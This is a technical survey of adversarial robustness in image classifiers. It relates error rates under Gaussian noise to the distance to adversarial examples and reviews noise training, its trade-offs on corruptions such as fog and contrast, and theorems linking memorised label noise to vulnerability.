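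Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the linear account only needs the gradient to stay roughly constant along the line, not perfect linearity. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients in the regions along the line and found an average error above 250%. This is evidence against treating the network as one flat plane, but it is weaker evidence against the $\sqrt{n}$ argument. A gradient has hundreds or thousands of components, and most of the difference could lie at right angles to the line. In that case, the loss would still rise steadily along the line even if the rest of the gradient changed completely. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured the damage from attacks and found that first-order predictions matched it closely.

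The evidence is weaker for the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear". Sotoudeh and Thakur also examined networks trained with PGD and with DiffAI, a method that trains on computed bounds for a whole region around each image. The same change in the input crossed up to five times fewer linear regions in these more robust networks than in ordinary ones. A network can be nearly linear around an image and still resist attack if its slope there is gentle enough.

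## How errors under random noise predict nearby adversarial examples

A linear classifier tolerates random noise about $\sqrt{n}$ times as large as the smallest change that fools it. If the decision boundary near an image is roughly flat, we can therefore use how often random noise causes an error to estimate how close the nearest adversarial example is. This is useful because the error rate is easy to measure, whereas the exact distance is impractical to compute.

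### Random directions and curved boundaries

The factor of $\sqrt{n}$ is a typical value, and individual random directions vary a lot. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance $D$ from an image, half of all random lines through the image cross the boundary within about $1.5\sqrt{n}\,D$ of the image, but one in ten is so nearly parallel to the boundary that it crosses at about $8\sqrt{n}\,D$ or farther.

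In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard extended the $\sqrt{n}$ relation to curved boundaries. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they take the largest ball that fits inside one class's region and touches the boundary there. They define the curvature as $1/R$, where $R$ is the smallest radius of these balls over all boundary points and both sides.

They also studied a case between noise and attack, which they call semi-random noise. The attacker receives a random subspace with $m$ of the $n$ dimensions and picks the worst change inside it. With $m = 1$ this is a single random line, and with $m = n$ it is an ordinary attack. If the boundary is flat enough, the smallest change that fools the classifier has a length of about

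$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}\;D.$$

An attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a change only ten times as long as usual.

The proof requires $D/R$ to be at most $0.2\,m/n$, and somewhat less when $m$ is small. This is very strict. For a CIFAR-10 image 0.2 from the boundary, with $m$ at 1% of $n$, $R$ must be at least 100, although the opposite corners of the whole pixel space are only 55 apart. A network may still follow the relation without meeting the condition. Fawzi and colleagues did not compute $R$, because doing so is very hard in so many dimensions. They instead drew two-dimensional slices through images and found boundaries that hardly bent, except at junctions where two of them met. These junctions don't matter, because the condition applies separately to each pair of classes.

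They then measured the relation on four networks, one for MNIST, one for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. For every image, they searched for the smallest change that fooled the network, first in the whole space and then in a random subspace, and compared the ratio of the two lengths with the predicted $\sqrt{n/m}$. The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction for every network, even when the subspace had only 1% of the dimensions. The spread was widest on MNIST, with a standard deviation of 0.34 for 1% subspaces, which have only about eight dimensions. These figures do not cover the purely random case, $m = 1$, where the theory allows far more variation.

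The subspace does not have to be random. Fawzi and colleagues built one from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and found a combination of them that was too faint to see but changed a network's output to "pineapple".

### From an error rate to a distance

Ford and colleagues start with a linear classifier. Let $u$ be the direction from the clean image straight towards its flat boundary, at distance $D$. The error set is then a half-space, everything on the far side of the plane. A noise vector $\xi$ causes an error only if its component along $u$ exceeds $D$, and the rest of the vector makes no difference. That component is a single normal random number with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the error rate is

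$$\mu = \Phi(-D/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal number falls below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

The minus sign is there because $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is negative for error rates below one half.

In Ford and colleagues' example, a linear classifier misclassifies 1% of inputs under noise with $\sigma = 0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) = -2.33$, the nearest error is $2.33\sigma = 0.23$ away. This distance is the same in any number of dimensions, but the noise gets longer as dimensions are added. In three dimensions, a typical noise vector has length 0.17, shorter than the distance to the error. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, its length is 5.54, about 24 times that distance.

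The distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls:

| Error rate under noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | $1.28\,\sigma$ |
| 1% | $2.33\,\sigma$ |
| 0.1% | $3.09\,\sigma$ |
| One in a million | $4.75\,\sigma$ |
| $10^{-15}$ | $7.94\,\sigma$ |

For a classifier with a flat boundary, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error. At $\sigma = 0.1$, a distance of 1 requires an error rate of about $10^{-23}$, which is far too low to check by sampling. Classifying a thousand noisy copies of an input without a mistake suggests an error rate below about 0.3%, which guarantees a distance of only about $2.7\sigma$ even if the boundary is flat.

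### Measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how far the networks depart from the formula. For each test image, they found the $\sigma$ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. They did this for three CIFAR-10 networks (one trained normally, one with Gaussian noise and one on adversarial examples) and two ImageNet networks (one trained normally and one with noise). For the noise training, they drew $\sigma$ from between 0 and 0.4. They sorted the images into groups of 50 and plotted the median of each group.

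Most of the points lay close to the line $D = 2.33\,\sigma$. The adversarial examples were therefore about as close as a linear model would predict from the error rates under noise, and strange pockets in the decision boundary aren't needed to explain their closeness. However, the search stopped at a distance of 1, so the plots can't show how far away the errors are for the most robust images. PGD can also miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter than the plotted ones.

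On average, noise training and adversarial training both increased the tolerated $\sigma$ and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training increased the tolerated $\sigma$ more, and adversarial training increased the distance more. The adversarially trained network departed most from the line, with errors further away than its performance under noise predicted. One possible reason is that an image can have several boundaries around it. With ten flat boundaries, all 0.3 away in different directions, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ crosses each about 0.135% of the time and causes about 1.35% errors in total. The formula converts that error rate to a distance of 0.22 instead of the true 0.3.

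A photograph of a panda from ImageNet shows where the formula works and where it falls short. Under noise with $\sigma = 0.08$, a network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the nearest "poodle" error, and a PGD attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189, while a typical noise vector had a length of about 31. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of 0.024. If the indri region were a half-space that close, it would contain about 38% of the noisy copies. Ford and colleagues don't report the error rate for indri, so it is unclear whether noise often produced this label or the region is too narrow for noise to hit. Either way, the error rate for one wrong class doesn't show how near the errors for other classes are.

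A CIFAR-10 image in the paper's appendix fits the formula better. With $\sigma = 0.05$, about 1.7% of the noisy copies were misclassified, which implies a distance of 0.11 to the nearest error, and PGD found one at 0.12. Ford and colleagues also averaged many of the misclassified copies. Averaging cancels most of the noise that differs between copies and keeps the part they have in common. The individual copies were about 2.8 from the clean image, while their average was only 0.33 away and was still misclassified. In some of their other slices through image space, however, the random error and the PGD error belonged to different classes.

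Networks trained on noise still make the errors that the formula relies on. A CIFAR-10 network trained at $\sigma = 0.15$ reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images. For a network trained and tested at $\sigma = 0.1$, about 40% of the test images had an error rate under noise of at least one in a thousand. If the boundaries around those images are roughly flat, each image has an error within a distance of 0.31.

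### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

The half-space formula assumes a flat boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a 1975 theorem, does not need this assumption, but it concerns a different distance, from a noisy copy of the image to the nearest error.

Let $E$ be the error set and $\mu$ the probability that a noisy copy falls in it. For any shape of $E$ and any $\epsilon$, the chance that a noisy copy lies within $\epsilon$ of an error satisfies

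$$\Pr\big[d(x+\xi,\,E) \le \epsilon\big] \;\ge\; \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \epsilon/\sigma\big).$$

Setting $\epsilon = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ makes the right-hand side $\Phi(0) = 1/2$. So if $\mu$ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, the same expression as before. If 1% of noisy copies are errors at $\sigma = 0.1$, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99.6% lie within 0.5.

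The classical isoperimetric theorem is that a circle has the shortest perimeter of any shape in the plane with a given area. A circle also gains the least area when its boundary moves outwards by a fixed distance. If we measure Gaussian probability instead of area, the shape that gains the least is a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. An error set of any other shape with the same probability $\mu$ is therefore within $\epsilon$ of at least as many noisy copies as a half-space is. If a classifier must misclassify 1% of its noisy inputs, putting all the errors behind a flat boundary leaves the fewest possible noisy inputs within $\epsilon$ of an error.

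The theorem limits how far a typical noisy copy is from an error, but the limit need not hold for the clean image, because almost no noisy copies land near it. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier is right everywhere within 5.71 of the clean image and wrong everywhere beyond. Under noise with $\sigma = 0.1$, about 1% of copies land outside that radius. A typical noisy copy is about 0.16 from an error, within the limit of 0.23, but the clean image is 5.71 from one. No real network behaves like this, but only measurements such as those on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet can establish that the clean images are close to errors too.

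Ford and colleagues also measured the distances from noisy images to errors. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran 200 steps of PGD from every copy and took the median distance. All five networks came close to the theoretical limit. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased these distances mainly by lowering the error rate under noise. A network near the limit can increase them much only by making fewer errors under noise. The certified radius of a smoothed classifier depends on the same function $\Phi^{-1}$.

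### Two spheres

Gaussian noise around a single image has a known distribution, so the inequality applies to it. Proving the same kind of result for clean inputs requires knowing their distribution, which nobody knows for photographs. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) therefore invented a simple data set in *Adversarial Spheres*. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in $n$ dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must predict which sphere the point is on.

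With $n = 500$, they trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran PGD from random points on the inner sphere, projecting back onto the sphere after every step so that each change produced another valid input of the same class. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

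Gilmer and colleagues proved that errors on this data set must be close if they exist at all. For a classifier that gets a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

This is the half-space formula with $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{n}$, the standard deviation of each coordinate on a sphere of radius 1. In 500 dimensions, the limit is 0.10 with 1% errors and only 0.23 with one error in ten million. They compared 60 trained networks of three designs with this limit, including one with eight layers and 29 million weights. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance was close to the limit.

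The theorem about the spheres applies only to classifiers that make some errors, so nearby errors are avoidable. Gilmer and colleagues trained a second network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, described by 500 coefficients. It separates the spheres perfectly if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited fresh data, it learned such a solution. With a million training points, it again made no errors in 20 million tests, but well over half the coefficients were outside that range. A typical input mixes all 500 directions, so the effects of coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out, but an attacker can move the input towards the directions with the worst coefficients. When the researchers started training from a perfect solution, adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 steps while the average loss kept falling. The average loss falls when the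 network becomes more confident on typical points, even if it starts making errors on extremely rare ones.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another way to avoid adversarial errors, which needs only a modest amount of data. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84. The method links every pair of points closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41, so the inner points form one tight cluster and the outer points remain isolated. A small change to a test point does not alter its links, so a classifier based on them makes almost no errors, natural or adversarial. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits only classifiers that make errors, but the method relies on distances specific to the spheres.

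The units also affect how alarming such a theorem is. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) studies classifiers with a flat boundary and, in the simplest case, Gaussian inputs with variance 1 in every coordinate. The share of inputs within a distance $r$ of the boundary is at most proportional to $r$, regardless of the number of dimensions. For a boundary through the centre of the data, only 8% of inputs lie within 0.1 of it. But a typical input in 500 dimensions has a length of 22 in these units, so scaling the inputs down to a sphere of radius 1 reduces the distance of 0.1 to 0.0045.

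The argument from clean test error does not hold for real images. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set for MNIST, a half-space along one of the directions in which digits vary most. It contains 1% of the images, but the average distance from an image to it is 6.59. A convolutional network they trained had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away on average. The spheres extend equally far in every direction, whereas the digits vary most along a few directions, so a classifier could in principle make its errors only at the far end of one of those. A 1% error rate on clean digits therefore doesn't force errors to be nearby, and this network's errors are much closer than they have to be. The error rate under Gaussian noise is more informative, because the noise spreads equally in every direction regardless of the data.

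### Noise as a test of defences, and an exception

If errors under noise and adversarial examples are linked, a defence that moves the boundary away from the data should also reduce errors under noise. Ford and colleagues tested this on several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression, random resizing and padding, a learned denoiser, and a method that displaces pixels. Earlier work had shown that these methods only hid the gradients from attackers. None of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. Counting errors on noisy images would have given researchers reason to doubt these defences, and it uses no gradients that a defence could mask.

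Ford and colleagues make this test their main recommendation in the published version of the paper, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019 with Gilmer now as first author. In that version's abstract, they propose test error on noisy images as a measure that researchers can compute in practice. In the preprint's abstract, they instead recommend broader benchmarks of damaged images, such as ImageNet-C. They claim in both versions that adversarial examples and errors under noise are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon".

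The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is an exception to this pattern. It resists small L-infinity changes much better than an ordinary network, but Ford and colleagues found that it performs worse under most kinds of noise.

| Test images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.3$ | 96.9% | 78.2% |
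| Pepper noise | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Gaussian noise along the 100 main directions of the data | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random small shifts of the pixels | 89.5% | 93.2% |

Most MNIST pixels are almost completely black or white, so a network can learn to start by rounding each pixel to one or the other. If it rounds at 0.5, a change of up to 0.3 per pixel leaves every black pixel black and every white pixel white. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ is unbounded, and it pushes about 4.8% of pixels across the threshold, or 37 in a 784-pixel image. Rounding then turns each of these from black to white or from white to black. Because rounding is highly nonlinear, there is no reason to expect the half-space formula to hold for such a network. Failing the noise test therefore suggests that a network has nearby adversarial examples but doesn't prove it. Rounding is much less useful on colour photographs,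 which contain every shade between dark and light.

### Directions in which the data never vary

The half-space formula links noise errors with adversarial errors, but it does not explain why a well-trained network makes either kind of error so close to clean images. Part of the reason is that the training images barely vary in some directions. For example, the corner pixels of an MNIST digit are almost always black. If a pixel is zero in every training image, the training loss does not depend on the weights attached to it, so those weights keep their random starting values. An attacker can then brighten the pixel so that these weights affect the network's output.

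The same applies to any direction in which the data do not vary. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each update to a unit's incoming weights is a sum of multiples of training inputs. If all the inputs lie in a subspace, so do all the updates, and the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its initial value. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that this unchanged part gives the network a large input gradient perpendicular to the subspace, and that an adversarial change exists in that direction. Smaller initial weights reduce the effect, as does weight decay, which also shrinks the part of the weights that the data leave unchanged. The theory covers two-layer networks and flat subspaces, and the question is open for data on a curved surface.

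Gaussian noise instead supplies data in every direction, so every weight affects the loss. In a linear model with squared error, noise multiplies the leftover part of the weights by $1 - \eta\sigma^2$ per step on average, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the leftover part falls to 37% of its starting value in about 10,000 steps, and it eventually vanishes. This is the extreme case of the shrinkage that Bishop's penalty causes in directions where the data hardly vary.

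Testing this explanation on photographs is difficult because nobody can say exactly which changes keep an image within the range of natural photographs. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built a data set that avoids this problem. A program turns a list of 1,200 random numbers into a curve and draws it as a 60 by 60 image. The classifier has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. The program can compute the true label for any list, so Kindermans and Staats could alter the numbers until the label changed and use the result to estimate how far each image was from the true boundary between the classes.

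They trained a standard 34-layer image network on 66 million such images, each used only once. It classified 98.75% of test images correctly, and its mistakes were mostly on hard cases. Of the misclassified images, 53% lay within the smallest measured distance of the true boundary, compared with 6% of images in general. In many of the misclassified images, the crossing was hard for a person to spot.

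Kindermans and Staats then attacked the pixels with PGD, limiting the L2 size of the change to 0.15, which is very hard to see. Accuracy fell to 12.86%. The errors occurred almost everywhere, on easy curves as often as on hard ones. When they instead attacked the 1,200 underlying numbers, so that every altered image was a properly drawn curve with a correct label, accuracy never fell below 94.8%. The two limits are not directly comparable, since one applies to pixels and the other to the underlying numbers. But accuracy under the second attack did not keep falling as they raised its limit, because large changes often turned a curve into an easier one.

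Training with Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.08$ on the pixels raised accuracy under the pixel attack from 12.86% to 92.84%. It removed most of the errors on easy images, and the remaining errors clustered near the true boundary, much as ordinary test errors do. But when the attacks on this network were split into parts, the part that left the range of properly drawn curves still caused most of the damage.

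The half-space formula helps explain why noise worked so much better here than it did on MNIST in 2014. An attack of size 0.15 is only 1.9 times $\sigma$. A flat boundary closer than that would cause errors on at least 3% of the noisy copies, often enough for training to correct them. An attack of size 0.30 is 3.75 times $\sigma$, and a flat boundary at that distance would cause errors on only about one noisy copy in 11,000.

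The protection was weaker for larger images. Kindermans and Staats doubled the resolution to 120 by 120, which quadruples the number of pixels, so an attack with the same change per pixel has twice the L2 size. Under attacks of that size, 0.30, the noise-trained network classified 88.52% of images correctly, although its accuracy on clean images was higher than before. They do not expect the method to scale indefinitely, because the volume around the data that training has to cover grows exponentially with the size of the attack. Their training set was also about 55 times as large as ImageNet and had perfectly consistent labels. They expect that networks trained on a larger and cleaner ImageNet would still have adversarial examples, but that noise training would defend against them somewhat better.

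## When noise makes a network more brittle

Training with noise can also do harm in two ways. A network can adapt so closely to the training noise that it gets worse at handling other kinds of image corruption, such as fog. And if the noise stays the same throughout training, or is in the labels, a large network can memorise it, which creates adversarial examples near images it classifies correctly.

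### Specialising in one kind of noise

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked 15 people to identify the breeds of dogs in photographs from ten options, and gave the same test to three ImageNet networks. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 200, presumably on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, which would make $\sigma$ about 0.78. The networks did about as well as people on clean photographs but far worse on noisy ones. Under heavy noise, they labeled almost every photograph as one of the same one or two breeds. Dodge and Karam then trained the networks further, adding noise of random strength to half the images in each batch. This improved the networks' accuracy on noisy photographs, but it stayed well below that of people.

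Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found instead that networks trained on a distortion consistently beat people on that distortion. The two experiments differ enough to explain the conflicting results. Dodge and Karam had only 250 training photographs, while Geirhos and colleagues trained from scratch on about a fifth of ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues also showed people each image for 200 milliseconds, whereas Dodge and Karam's subjects typically spent six seconds on an undistorted image.

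The advantage over people did not extend to other distortions. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and tested it on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount within fixed bounds. The network did no better than chance, which is 6.25% for their 16 classes. Training on uniform noise did not make a network robust to salt-and-pepper noise either, although the two look similar to people.

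A network could learn to handle salt-and-pepper noise and still fail on uniform noise, or the reverse. Salt-and-pepper noise leaves most pixels untouched, so a network can ignore pixels that are exactly black or white and rely on their neighbours. This does nothing against uniform noise, which alters every pixel. Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours cuts uniform noise to a third of its strength, but turns a white speck into a grey blotch. Noise in the hidden layers is similarly specific. Preble and colleagues found that noise shaped by one natural change gave little protection against most others.

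### Gains and losses on other corruptions

Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noise with $\sigma$ drawn from between 0 and 0.4, and compared it with an ordinary network on the corruptions of ImageNet-C. These are some of the accuracies, averaged over five levels of severity:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 38.7% | 67.5% |
| Impulse noise | 38.0% | 66.4% |
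| Glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| Pixelation | 42.8% | 51.8% |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Brightness | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Average of 11 corruptions | 45.0% | 52.6% |

The average excludes Gaussian noise, because one of the networks was trained on it, but includes two similar kinds of noise, shot noise and impulse noise. These two account for about two thirds of the improvement. Average accuracy on the other nine corruptions rose only from 46.4% to 49.4%.

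The accuracy lost on fog and contrast grows with severity. In the lightest fog, noise training lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 65.1%, and in the heaviest from 51.0% to 39.6%. The loss was much larger on CIFAR-10. With the strongest reduction in contrast, an ordinary network classified 85.7% of images correctly, while one trained with noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ classified only 19.4% correctly.

The measured effect of noise training can also depend on the file format of the test images. Ford and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory and passed the images straight to the network, whereas the public version of ImageNet-C stores the same images as JPEG files. On the most severe Gaussian noise, this compression alone cut the noise-trained network's accuracy from 57% to 10%, although a person can hardly see the difference. Over all severities, noise training raised accuracy under Gaussian noise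 by 27 points without compression, but by less than 4 with it. JPEG compression alters fine detail, so the compressed noise no longer has the statistics of the noise used in training. Compression also removed most of the noise-trained network's disadvantage on fog and contrast. At the middle severity, both networks scored about 42% on contrast and 51% on fog.

A network can also specialise in its training images. The CIFAR-10 network trained at $\sigma = 0.15$ did much worse on noisy test images than on noisy training images, and this gap widens as the noise gets stronger. Test accuracy fell from 94.8% at $\sigma = 0.025$ to 62.2% at $\sigma = 0.25$, while training accuracy never fell below 99.4%. Adding fresh noise each time an image is shown evidently does not stop a large network from learning its training images individually.

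### Why fog and contrast suffer

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains the losses in terms of frequency. Any image is a sum of waves of brightness. The long waves, or low frequencies, make up broad areas of light and dark, while the short waves, or high frequencies, make up edges, fine textures and speckle. In photographs the low frequencies are much stronger, but Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it obscures the fine detail and barely affects the broad areas.

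A network trained on such images learns to rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones. For a linear model, this follows from Bishop's penalty, which shrinks the weights most in directions where the data vary least. Fog and contrast changes mainly disturb the low frequencies, which the network now depends on.

Both the low and the high frequencies in an image are useful to a classifier. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images, and accuracy was above 30% with only blobs of colour left and about 50% with only fine detail that is nearly invisible to people. They also tested which frequencies a network is sensitive to by adding waves with an L2 norm of 4, one at a time, to CIFAR-10 test images. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training removed most of the errors at high frequencies but made the network slightly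 worse at the lowest. When random noise was confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the noise-trained one.

A filter gives more direct evidence because it produces much the same pattern without noise in training. Yin and colleagues put a filter that removes high frequencies in front of a CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast, but rose from 67.7% to 74.5% on shot noise.

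Training on low-frequency noise can make a network worse at handling fog, although the success of high-frequency noise against high-frequency damage suggests it should help. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that had the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, even though it became less sensitive to individual low-frequency waves. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of a photograph's content. Real fog also has a structure that random waves lack. Noise training also lowered accuracy on motion-blurred CIFAR-10 images, from 80.8% to 77.2%, although it should have helped because motion blur removes fine detail.

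Noise training moved the nearest errors further away in Ford's experiments, so these losses do not mean that it makes a network easier to attack. Ignoring high frequencies would not be enough to stop an attacker, because Yin and colleagues found that an ordinary network was vulnerable at almost every frequency. The adversarial changes they found for that network contained more fine detail than photographs do, but an attacker who couldn't use high frequencies could use the others.

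### How much noise, and how varied

Less noise can work better than more. On CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues measured an average accuracy over the corruptions of 76.3% for an ordinary network, 81.2% for one trained with $\sigma$ up to 0.1, and 74.7% for one trained with $\sigma$ up to 0.4. Earlier attempts to use Gaussian noise against other corruptions had given mixed results. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), Rusak and colleagues tuned $\sigma$, added noise to only half of each batch to protect accuracy on clean images, and found that well-tuned noise also makes the network more robust to corruptions it has never seen.

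This is compatible with Ford's results, because an average can improve while performance on fog and contrast gets worse. The size of the improvement also depends on how the average is calculated. In Yin's CIFAR-10 tests, noise training raised average accuracy over the corruptions from 77% to 83%, but barely improved a common benchmark score, from 100 to 98 (lower is better). That score divides each error rate by the ordinary network's before averaging, so it was strongly affected by fog, where noise training nearly tripled the error rate from 10% to 28%.

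*Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) recommends drawing the noise strength $\sigma$ at random, because a network can memorise one fixed noise level and then do badly on others. More varied changes to the training images can avoid the trade-off with fog almost entirely. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, after removing those that change brightness and contrast, because the benchmark includes both. It reached 95% on fog and on contrast, and did worse than ordinary training only on pixelated images. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) describes a method that adds waves of many frequencies during training and makes a CIFAR-10 network much less sensitive across the whole frequency range.

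Noise training also reduces accuracy on clean images somewhat. For Ford's ImageNet networks, it fell from 75.9% without noise to 74.2% at $\sigma = 0.4$ and 72.4% at $\sigma = 0.8$. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues measured a drop from 96.3% to 93.7% for $\sigma$ up to 0.1. The frequency account also explains this loss. As *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) points out, a network that gives up high-frequency detail loses information it could have used on clean images.

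Distorting a small share of the training images may be enough to make a network much more robust to that distortion. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) varied the share from 0 to 100% on CIFAR-10, using Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise or blur, with ten runs at each level. When salt-and-pepper noise covered a fifth of the pixels, a network trained on clean images had an accuracy of about 25%. Adding noise to 10 to 20% of the training images raised this to about 91%, and accuracy on clean images stayed within about a point of its usual 92%. For all three distortions, distorting 10% of the training images was enough for most of the gain. But they tested each network only on clean images and on the distortion it had trained on, so they didn't measure robustness to fog or to adversarial attacks.

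Their description suggests that they added the noise to the chosen images before training began. If so, the network saw the same noisy version of each image every time.

### When a network memorises the noise

A large network can exactly fit noise that stays the same throughout training, but it cannot memorise noise that changes each time an example is shown. Fitting fixed noise does little harm if the noise affects only the inputs and the labels are still right, because a slightly noisy picture of a cat still shows a cat. If the noise is in the labels, a network that fits the data exactly must give wrong answers at some points.

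A one-dimensional example shows how such a network can keep its test accuracy and still become vulnerable. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and all belong to class A, but ten of the 1,000 training examples are wrongly labeled B. A classifier fits these labels by predicting B in an interval 0.0001 wide around each of the ten points and A everywhere else. Its test error is 0.1%. An attacker who can move an input by up to 0.05 can cause an error on any input within 0.05 of one of those points, and usually nearly two thirds of inputs are that close. With 50 wrong labels, the test error is only 0.5%, but the attacker succeeds on almost all inputs.

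In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) produced this effect in a network. They took one MNIST image of a 0 and one of a 1, made 4,000 noisy copies in total, and flipped some of the labels. When the noise was weak, the copies of each digit were nearly identical, so the network could not fit the wrong labels, and errors on test images and under attack both stayed low. When the noise was strong, each copy had a distinctive pattern that let the network memorise its label. With a noise variance of 1, the test error stayed near zero over a range of label error rates while the error under PGD rose steeply.

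The timing supports this explanation. Early in training, when the network classified the correctly labelled examples well but had not yet fitted the wrong labels, there were far fewer adversarial examples than after it had fitted everything. In the network's last hidden layer, most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples. Stopping training early can therefore reduce vulnerability.

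On the full MNIST set, the error under attack also rose much faster than the test error as Sanyal and colleagues randomised more labels. With 15% randomised, an ordinary network still fitted every training label, while a network trained on PGD examples failed to fit 997, of which 994 had been randomised. Sanyal and colleagues infer that adversarial training avoids memorising label noise, but it seems to have avoided only a small part of it. If they used all 60,000 training images, randomising 15% of the labels made about 8,100 of them wrong, and the adversarially trained network still fitted most of those.

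### A theorem about wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues also proved that any classifier that fits wrong labels is vulnerable, provided the data fall into small clusters, each with a single true class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumption about clusters. Their theorem assumes the following:

- There are two classes, and every input has one correct label.
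- The $N$ training inputs are independent draws from the same distribution as the test inputs.
- Each training label is wrong with probability $q$, independently of the others and of the input.
- The classifier reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones.

Choose any bounded region that contains a share $P$ of the inputs, and let $K$ be the number of balls of radius $\epsilon/2$ needed to cover it. If

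$$N \ge \frac{8K}{Pq}\,\ln(200K),$$

then with a probability of at least 99%, an attacker with limit $\epsilon$ can cause an error on at least a share $P/4$ of all inputs. This holds for every kind of classifier and training method, and for L2 and L-infinity limits alike.

The proof works because any two points in the same ball are at most $\epsilon$ apart. With enough training examples, every ball that holds a large enough share of the inputs contains a mislabelled example of its more common class. The classifier gives the wrong answer there, and an attacker can move any input of that class in the ball to that point.

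If 100 balls cover all the data and 1% of the labels are wrong, about 790,000 examples guarantee that at least a quarter of inputs are vulnerable. Images need far too many balls for this guarantee to apply to real datasets. With an L-infinity limit of 0.2, each ball is a cube of side 0.2, and covering the whole pixel space of MNIST takes $5^{784}$ cubes, or about $10^{548}$. Paleka and Sanyal estimate, more roughly, that the guarantee would need $10^{784}$ examples. Yet the effect appears in practice with 50,000 examples. Real digits fill only a small part of pixel space, which lowers the number needed, but apparently not by enough. On CIFAR-10, the theorem would match the measured effect only if the images varied in fewer than two dimensions.

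Without further assumptions, the theorem cannot be much stronger. Paleka and Sanyal describe data spread evenly over a sphere, where the training points are so far apart that a classifier can confine each wrong answer to a tiny patch that hardly any test input comes near. Real networks must therefore be spreading their wrong answers more widely than they need to. They illustrate this with data that lie on a line in a plane. A classifier can give the wrong answer on only a very short stretch of the line but over a wide area just above it, so that the region of wrong answers is shaped like a T. Accuracy is high because test inputs lie on the line, but an attacker can push them up into the crossbar.

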